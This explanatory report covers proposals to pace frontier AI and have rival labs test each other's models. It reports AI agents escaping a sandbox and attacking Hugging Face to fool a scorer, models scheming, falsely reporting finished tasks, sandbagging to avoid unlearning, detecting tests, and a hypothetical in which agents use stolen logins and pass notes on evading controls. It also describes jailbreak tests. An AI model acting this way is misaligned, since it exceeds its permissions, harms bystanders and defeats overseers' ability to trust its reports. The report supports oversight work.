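He somewhat overstated the evidence when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" attacking targets unrelated to their task. Some agents refused to join in, and those that did were usually trying to fool the test's scorer, so in their own reasoning the target was related to the task. His warning to other companies not to treat this as OpenAI's failure alone was better supported, since he acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

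Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm that they do. Training and technical progress would continue. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

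His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

Each frontier company would take in **embedded evaluators**, a team from a group such as METR. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's most candid argument for it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

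Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments where possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. This adds to his earlier position. In June, The Decoder described him as treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies.

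*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he thought, those projects would take the lead, run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain the power to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

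If the American lead is six months, companies in democracies could give up six months at most, but Amodei wanted a year or two. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold China back, so the plan would provide the time he asked for only if its hardest step succeeded.

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country can lead in models, robots, factories or cyber defence, and a small lead in one of them does not amount to military domination. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. This is less of a contradiction than Bauschard suggests, because AI could be obedient for some years, and dangerous in Chinese hands, before it became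 uncontrollable. His warning about war is harder to answer. If China believed that an American company was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack Taiwan or American AI projects first, and the race would then have caused the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, also objects to Amodei as the plan's author, quoting his remark to CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Chinese officials have little reason to trust a plan from someone who wants to preserve an American lead, although a hawk can still negotiate an arms agreement.

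### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied

A few days before the essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements in a policy post and said the company would work with other frontier developers with or without government support. According to Huamani, Lehane wanted common testing and independent assessment, rules for reporting incidents, stronger cybersecurity, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He also said OpenAI would support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop".

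Altman then told a staff meeting that OpenAI might slow down and wanted rivals to do the same, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it would have given up less by slowing down than a company with spare chips.

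On 12 September Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more reserved. He called the direction correct but said "the details need working through", and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. None of these replies included an amount or a start date for a company's slowdown.

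### "Dario is right"

Musk's repost came before either of theirs and surprised people in the industry. Mok quotes an Axios timeline as saying that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That can only refer to recent calls, since he signed the pause letter in 2023. His repost endorsed an essay whose author thought that pause made little sense.

Musk followed up with posts about his long record of warnings. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he again called artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. 澎湃新闻 reported that he then clarified that he meant the danger and not the whole plan. He repeated this at the summit. By 17 September the three-word post had 12.3 million views.

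### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of their models to make them seem more valuable and to invite regulation that would favor the leading companies. The timing added to this suspicion, because Anthropic had submitted a draft filing for a share sale in early June. 澎湃新闻, citing Reuters, reported that the company hoped to raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

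Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too. Hubinger works for Anthropic, but saying publicly that the company has no plan to control its future product seems unlikely to attract investors. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has given the same range of estimates for years, and Amodei also gave his 25% estimate well before the share sale.

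In his essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype or seeking regulatory capture. Axios' reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". They also observed that the companies were still moving at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

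The criticism is stronger when aimed at the proposed remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead, so Anthropic would give up less than its competitors even if the warning is sincere.

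OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence. Altman said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision is costly if the stated reason is the real one. Mok does not doubt the leaders' sincerity outright, but thought their posts on 12 September seemed almost coordinated and warned against overlooking their financial and political interests.

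Kevin Bass, a technology commentator, made a similar accusation against the outside evaluators. According to Topçu, he claimed on X that METR and other safety groups receive money from organisations linked to funds that own Anthropic shares. He asked Congress to investigate, and accused Anthropic of building a regulatory mechanism that nobody could stop. Topçu names no fund and gives no amounts, so the specific claim is unproven. The general connection is plausible, because some early investors in Anthropic, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are also among the largest donors to AI safety work.

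METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which partly addresses this, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator whose donor owns Anthropic shares has a weaker conflict of interest than one on Anthropic's payroll, but still has one. METR's critical findings about the Hugging Face incident don't help settle the matter, because they concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

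Amodei's comparison with banking is useful. Some American bank supervisors work for an agency that banks fund through compulsory fees, so industry money does not make supervision worthless. But those supervisors are public officials who can order a bank to change its practices. Under the step Anthropic adopted in September, evaluators could look and report, but Anthropic would still decide what to do about their findings.

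## How rival companies would test each other's models

Musk wants competitors to inspect a company's models so that the company doesn't choose its own inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to trying this in 2025, when they tested each other's models. Those models were already on sale, whereas Musk wants rivals to start testing before release, while the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back.

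### From regular calls to tests before release

Musk first proposed a looser version in July. He told the *Economist* that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Rivals would also get a week or two with each new model before its release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company had been told of a problem and was not working on it. Musk thought officials who weren't building frontier models would struggle to judge whether one was fit for release. He wanted the system to start immediately. He recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so he was not reacting to that.

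Something like the calls Musk proposed already existed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, though they don't show each other unreleased models. Musk's company, xAI, was not a member in July.

At the summit, Musk focused on the tests. He listed five American companies and three or four Chinese ones, so every new model would have seven or eight outside reviewers. He said nobody needed to convene the United Nations General Assembly for this, 李 reports.

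### How a review would work

The developer gives its rivals API access to a finished model, which stays on the developer's computers. Each rival then runs the safety tests it has built for its own models. Musk wanted this variety of tests because eight teams with different methods should find more problems than one team working eight times as long.

The developer's computers log every request. Musk relies on these logs to catch a reviewer who is really there to copy the model. He also suggested publishing the companies' testing tools as open source so that more companies could take part.

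That suggestion conflicts with one of his reasons for the scheme. He worries that developers tune their models to pass familiar tests without making the models any safer, and publishing every test would make this easier. A sensible compromise would be to publish the software that runs the tests but keep the questions secret until the review is over, and then write new ones.

If a rival finds something dangerous, it raises the alarm. Musk did not explain who should hear it first, how serious a fault has to be, or how long the developer gets to fix it. An immediate public alarm could do harm, for example by showing people how to get nerve agent recipes out of a model. Security researchers who find holes in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. A two-week review would need a much shorter deadline, or a promise from the developer not to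 release the model until it has fixed the fault.

The reviewers would also need a written right to publish, because a company that edits its auditors' reports is unlikely to let competitors publish freely. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* cites an October Reuters report that the two companies had sought control over what independent auditors could publish about them. OpenAI said it made its cuts to protect confidential information.

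### Why Musk thinks developers miss things

Musk compared a developer testing its own model to an author who proofreads their own book and gradually stops seeing the mistakes. The comparison is fair because the people who build a model also decide what to test it for, so a danger they didn't think of during training probably won't occur to them during testing either. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had argued for cross-company testing a year earlier, in an interview with Zeff (2025) for *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic has also said no single team can cover every useful test.

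Developers catch some faults themselves. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn after its own tests found deceptive behaviour, according to Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026). This reflects well on OpenAI's testers, but only a second set of tests could show how many faults they missed.

One of the summit hosts suggested that rivals could also check whether a company was exaggerating what its model can do, and Musk agreed. This would be useful to investors as well as to people worried about safety.

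Musk's remaining reason is speed. Companies can start without a new law, and they have already tested each other's models voluntarily. But a company can withdraw at any time, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

### The comparison with film ratings

According to 李, Musk pointed to the American film industry, which responded to pressure from government censors by rating its own films. He said similar arrangements worked well for video games.

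The history is roughly right. Hollywood introduced its ratings in 1968, and the games industry set up its own ratings board in 1994 after US Senate hearings. Both industries acted to keep the government out, which is what Musk hopes AI companies will do.

However, an industry body employs parents to rate films, rather than having Disney rate Warner's, and the games board has its own raters. Both are central organisations with permanent staff and published categories, so they are much closer to a shared testing institute than to mutual testing.

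Film raters also have an easier job than model testers would. They can watch the whole film, and audiences will see the same one, but nobody can read every answer a model might give. A wrong rating means that some children see a film they shouldn't, so the industry can tolerate a few mistakes.

The ratings work partly because cinemas enforce them. No law requires a studio to submit a film, but many large chains are reluctant to show one without a rating. AI has no equivalent yet, but cloud providers or large customers could refuse models that rivals had not tested. Several of the biggest cloud providers, however, are themselves AI developers or own shares in one.

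American nuclear power is a better comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include engineers on loan from other companies to inspect each plant. Many people in the industry credit these peer reviews with making plants safer. The companies had good reason to be honest, because another accident anywhere could have closed all of them. But most sold power in separate regions and weren't competing for the same customers, and a government regulator that could shut down a plant backed the inspections.

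### The 2025 exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe how the models behave with less protection than ordinary customers get.

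OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's training) | Disguised forbidden requests in various ways | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Invented facts | Asked factual questions without letting the models search the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made up more answers |
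| Scheming | Put models in 13 situations that tempted them to cheat or lie, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

In one of the jailbreak tests, a model had to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. No model broke the rules when a message announced that it had won "Tutor of the Month" and could ignore them for a day. A calm request from someone who claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's methods worked best, succeeding with all but one model, and a tester who tried only elaborate tricks would have missed it.

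OpenAI built the scheming tests with Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a powerful tool, and then faces a situation where using it would give a much better result. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. Overall, the two companies' models barely differed.

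Anthropic tested for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The exercise shows that rivals can test each other's models without a law requiring it, and publish unflattering results about themselves. It is weaker evidence that they find problems the developer has missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on, though it valued Anthropic's tests in areas it covered less, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". That gain is modest, but a review would probably add more for a new model that its developer had studied for only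 a few weeks.

Such tests can also raise false alarms. In one jailbreak test, Claude at first seemed clearly weaker than o3. OpenAI found that its automatic grader had marked some answers wrongly, and after allowing for the errors, it judged the models about equal. OpenAI had time to check, and no product launch depended on the result. In the last days of a two-week review, a similar mistake could needlessly delay a rival's model.

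Companies can also withdraw a rival's access to their models. Soon after the exercise, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to a repost of the Techzine article, though both companies said the decision was unrelated to the tests.

Companies don't need an agreement to test models that are already public. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic put 14 models through simulations designed to draw out bad behaviour. Eight came from competitors: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most of the rivals on Musk's list are therefore testing or being tested already. His proposal would let them test each other's models before release. Early testing matters most for models that anyone can download, as many of the Chinese ones are, because their developers can't withdraw them once they're released.

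### The 2026 agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to making the arrangement permanent. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that they had worked on it before that summer's security incidents and the warnings from inside the industry. According to the summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement early in the year to run a series of tests for weaknesses and possible dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

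The agreement would have fallen short of what Musk wants even if they had signed it, because it covered only two companies and left out the period before release. It would mainly have turned the 2025 exercise into a legal obligation.

It is unclear what happened to the proposed testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. 华尔街见闻 reports in its headline that the companies are still in talks, but the article describes discussions from earlier in the year. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the agreement reached the contract stage and was then abandoned "for unknown reasons". His source is a podcast's summary of the news, so his account is third-hand.

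Ehsan nevertheless offers an explanation for the end of the deal. A company would be hurt immediately by showing a competitor where its model breaks, while the benefit to safety would be spread across everyone. Its lawyers might advise against that even if its researchers were keen. This is plausible, but it is his guess, since nobody has publicly explained why the deal ended. A quarrel over terms, a shortage of staff or the July incident could explain it equally well. The deal's terms are better evidence of what worried the companies. They excluded unreleased models and banned keeping data, which suggests that the companies feared losing secrets more than they feared embarrassment.

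### Competition law

Rivals who meet to discuss their unreleased products can easily break competition law. On 18 September, in the same week as Musk's talk, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

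The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and he asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's answer as proof that they went ahead anyway.

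The suit concerns the slowdown, not mutual testing, which is easier to defend. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to give customers less. Testing each other's products and then deciding separately what to sell is closer to setting technical standards, which American courts usually treat more leniently. The companies would still have to keep prices, launch dates and business plans out of the discussion.

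The companies could give the tests consequences by agreeing not to release any model that two rivals had judged dangerous. This would make the reviews far more effective, but it would also let two competitors keep a third out of the market. The stronger the agreement, the more it would need the government's approval, and Musk was trying to avoid the delay of getting it.

### Trade secrets and copying

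Musk is partly right that the logs would reveal a reviewer who was copying the model. Copying a model's general abilities takes different requests from testing it for dangerous behaviour, so a developer could notice thousands of ordinary maths and programming questions.

Some of the most useful safety tests look just like ordinary work, though. To find out whether an agent cheats, a reviewer has to give it long, realistic tasks, and records of a strong model completing them are excellent training material. A rival may not need many records. In early 2025, researchers trained a model called s1 on 1,000 worked examples from Google's Gemini, which greatly improved its mathematics. A company can check its logs to see what a reviewer asked, but not what the reviewer later did with the answers.

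The draft agreement's ban on keeping data is a better protection, and it would be more convincing if the reviewers worked on computers that the developer controls. The developer could also limit the number of requests, though that would limit the tests too.

Early access carries risks besides copying. A company that gets a rival's model two weeks early learns how good it is and roughly when it will come out, and can adjust its own launch or prices. For a publicly traded company such as SpaceX, this would also be inside information, and it would be illegal for staff to trade on it.

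Including Chinese companies makes the scheme harder to carry out. American export controls are meant to preserve a lead over China, and giving Chinese companies early access to every American frontier model would reduce that lead. Musk has good reason to want them included, because a dangerous Chinese model would be dangerous everywhere. The American and Chinese companies could start with a smaller exchange that covers only hacking and biological weapons, with a neutral body running the tests.

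### Rivals' motives

A company testing a competitor's model has an obvious reason to exaggerate its risks. If Anthropic could delay a Grok model for a month by calling it unsafe, it would gain a month of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic already use safety policy in ways that affect their rivals. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that in July the two were lobbying to make sure Meta and SpaceXAI also had to comply with the government's requirements. Equal rules are a reasonable request, and they would also suit OpenAI and Anthropic.

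Rivals would also have reasons to go easy on each other. Each company's own models would soon be tested too, so a company that embarrasses a rival can expect the same in return. All of them also benefit if the public believes that AI is under control. Ehsan warns that leading companies could end up certifying each other, which would keep smaller competitors out without making anyone safer.

The best way to prevent exaggeration is to require a reviewer that reports a fault to hand over the exact requests and answers, so that others can repeat the test. Leniency is harder to detect because it leaves no evidence. Having many reviewers helps, since an agreement among eight companies to stay silent about each other's faults fails if one of them breaks it, and Musk seems unlikely to stay silent about OpenAI's. An independent body could also occasionally plant a known fault in a model in secret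 and see which reviewers find it.

The 2025 exercise is mildly encouraging on both counts. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved well, and OpenAI reported that Claude handled conflicting instructions better than OpenAI's own models. But neither company had much to gain by cheating, because the models were already on the market.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test. In the 2025 exercise, Opus 4 reasoned that one scenario "might be a test of decision-making under pressure", and o3 decided that an impossible task was probably a trap. OpenAI warned that this made the results harder to interpret.

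Models can also hide their abilities. In another scenario, o3 concluded that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored above 50%, so it planned to answer some questions wrong on purpose. A reviewer who saw only the score would have underestimated the model's abilities.

In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried a report from The Decoder saying that, according to OpenAI, newer models increasingly detect safety tests and change their answers in response.

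A model may have been trained on its own developer's tests, or descriptions of them, so a competitor's private tests should be less familiar. But these tests can still look artificial. The most convincing tests would imitate real customers' work, and the developer has the best records of how customers use its models. It could share some of these records with reviewers after removing personal details, although this would raise the trade secret problem again.

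### What an API cannot show

A reviewer using an API can see a model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning, but not its training data, its internal workings, or what it did inside the company before the review.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a rival with API access would, and failed. Luck or skill might partly explain the result, since only one team had such limited access, but the other teams' methods depended heavily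 on access that the fourth did not have.

Even ordinary API limits get in the way. In 2025 they kept one OpenAI model, o3-pro, out of Anthropic's tests, VentureBeat reports.

A developer won't give competitors access to the inside of a model, which is the most valuable thing it owns, but it might give that access to a neutral organisation. In 2025, METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in the report that the risk of a model's sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible", and they published METR's review alongside it. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would go further because they would observe the training process directly. Their inside access and rivals' fresh tests would cover each other's gaps fairly well.

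### No power to stop a release

Musk's plan would allow a developer to release a model the day after receiving seven damning reviews. He thinks the risk of liability would deter it. Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag and something then went wrong, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

A competitor's written warning would be strong evidence in court that the company knew about the risk. But liability deters a company only if someone is left to sue it and it has enough money to pay. Those conditions would hold if a chatbot helped somebody poison a neighbour, but not if AI caused human extinction or even a disaster that cost more than the company is worth.

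The threat of lawsuits also discourages companies from joining. Ehsan points out that a company that accepts tests ends up with a file of warnings that it wouldn't have if it refused. He concludes that only a rule that applies to every company could work. A government could achieve much the same by treating refusal as evidence of carelessness, or by limiting the liability of companies that take part and fix what the reviewers find.

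Musk's July version had a partial answer, because the government would act when a company ignored a problem. Officials would need the legal power to stop a release and enough expertise to settle a technical argument between competitors. Musk doubted that they had the expertise, but they could hire experts. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model for a limited period before its release and gave OpenAI their findings first.

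### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

Musk presented mutual testing as a response to the attack, but a review just before release would almost certainly not have prevented it. The agents broke out during OpenAI's own tests, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, came out that summer, so rivals could in theory have reviewed it beforehand. They might have noticed that it tended to break rules on very hard tasks. But this tendency could be far weaker when a model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so a rival who tested it in a similar setting would probably have seen little rule-breaking.

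The regular calls Musk proposed in July might have done more, since OpenAI could have told the others in late May that an agent had got online without permission. But OpenAI's leaders did not know the full extent of the problem, so they could not have shared it. To prevent such incidents, a company needs to monitor its models from the start of training, and outsiders can check that it does so only if they are inside the company at the time.

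Mutual testing could even add to this danger. The model would stay with its developer, but in a hacking test the agent's commands run on the reviewer's computers. Seven companies would run these tests on an unfamiliar model, probably with some safeguards relaxed, and each would need a sandbox that can contain the agent, which OpenAI's failed to do. The companies should at least agree on minimum standards for isolation before they test each other's models.

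### A two-week review, worked through

Suppose a company gives a new model to seven rivals for 14 days. The model has four faults, which nobody knows about:

- **A weapons jailbreak.** If someone phrases a request in a particular style, the model gives dangerous chemical instructions once in 50 attempts.
- **Stolen logins.** When an agent gets stuck on a long task, once in 5,000 tasks it uses login details that it has no permission to use.
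- **Stolen logins, concealed.** The model has a second fault like the last one and equally common, but it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those.
- **Secret messages.** Agents that work for weeks on the developer's own network leave each other notes about how to get around its controls.

Each rival has time for 500 attempts at the jailbreak and 2,000 long agent tasks. If every attempt is independent and the reviewers recognise a fault when they see it, their chances of seeing each one at least once are:

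| Fault | One reviewer | Seven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons jailbreak | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Stolen logins | 33% | 94% |
| Stolen logins, concealed | 4% | 24% |
| Secret messages | 0% | 0% |

The second fault has a 0.9998 chance of not appearing in any single task, so a reviewer who runs 2,000 tasks has a 67% chance (0.9998^2,000) of missing it. Seven reviewers who run 14,000 tasks between them have a 6% chance of missing it. This is the best argument for Musk's scheme, but it holds only if the reviewers run different tasks. If they all used the same published tasks, and those tasks did not trigger the fault, all seven would miss it.

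On day 3, a reviewer finds the jailbreak. The developer retrains the model and sends out a new version on day 7. Testing is meant to find such flaws, but half the time is gone, and the first week's results apply to a model that nobody will release. Some reviewers start again, while others carry on and hope that the retraining changed nothing else.

On day 10, another reviewer sees an agent use a stolen login. The developer asks for proof, so the reviewer repeats the task 100 times. If the fault appears once in 5,000 tasks, the reviewer has only a 2% chance of seeing it again. Requiring repeatable evidence protects developers from dishonest rivals, but it also lets them dismiss a rare fault as a fluke. In this case, the developer can't deny the first incident because its own logs recorded it.

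Nobody finds the concealed fault in this example, as would happen about three times in four. On day 14 the developer must either release the model with one known fault it can't reliably reproduce or ask for more time while its competitors sell theirs. If it releases the model and customers give it a million long tasks a day, each of the two login faults will appear about 200 times a day, including the concealed one, because customers aren't running tests.

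The companies would also have to do this repeatedly. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) lists five new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released around the end of September. With seven reviewers each, that makes 35 reviews for two companies' products. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on the 29th, so a two-week review that began when the first was ready would still have been running when the second launched. The reviewers could save time by testing only the changes in minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and developers would probably want their own to count.

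## What companies and governments did after the summit

No rival had agreed to Musk's testing proposal by 15 September, the day after he made it. Two weeks later, Musk signed a White House accord in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors, and in December the companies set deadlines for hiring them. Neither the accord nor the deadlines require companies to let competitors test their models. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without xAI as a founder.

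### The case against a slowdown

Other industry leaders argued that week about Amodei's slowdown. Two days after Musk's talk, Huamani described their positions and included Musk's idea that rival companies test each other's models, but quoted no reply to it.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI. He said each company should pace itself until it was confident that the market would appreciate what it released. He saw no need for new laws because market forces were already at work. He also treats safety as an engineering problem. After a White House meeting on 29 September, he said companies were developing technology to make AI safer as well as more capable, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If he is right, a slowdown could delay safer models along with more powerful ones.

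Companies have much less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers than to fix faults their customers notice. A company whose agents delete its customers' files will lose those customers. But Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke in, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relied on the law to cover such cases. He wrote that every lab had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and could act without the others, and that companies already faced "significant liability" for harm. This is a better argument than Huang's, because a bystander can sue. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, Duball reports, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

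Nobody yet knows whether a court will accept that. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. A company that can't predict what it would owe for an accident may well spend too little to prevent one.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against both men. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that emails seen by the newspaper show executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had customers to lose and could have expected lawsuits, but neither made it take more care.

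Huang and Zuckerberg also had business reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia earns more when companies train larger models, and Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders. Neither these reasons nor Anthropic's lead disproves the arguments that Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei made.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had a different objection. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but said the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He wanted other companies, other countries and academics to have a say. His objection also applies to Musk's plan, which would have eight or nine developers do the testing. Microsoft was not on Musk's list, so Nadella was partly defending his own company's place, but a university or a small country would have the same complaint.

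### Talks among three rivals

On 15 September, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping each other. Lehane saw no need for a waiver from competition law, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

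Airlines share reports of near misses, and the practice has helped make flying very safe. But an airline that ignores what it learns from a rival's accident risks having regulators ground its aircraft. AI companies would be copying the cooperation without facing a similar risk.

Congress was separately considering a waiver. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Their text had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's source. It would probably protect rivals who told each other about a dangerous fault, the legally safest part of mutual testing, but it is less clear that it would protect an agreement to hold back a model because of that fault. Claims Journal said any AI law was unlikely to pass before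 the end of the year.

OpenAI said the same day that the three companies were also exploring a body to regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### The planned standards body

By 24 September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

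The idea dates from 14 July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body instead of a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. He thought the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could attract top technical staff and afford the computing power for large tests.

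The companies had first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李佳 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

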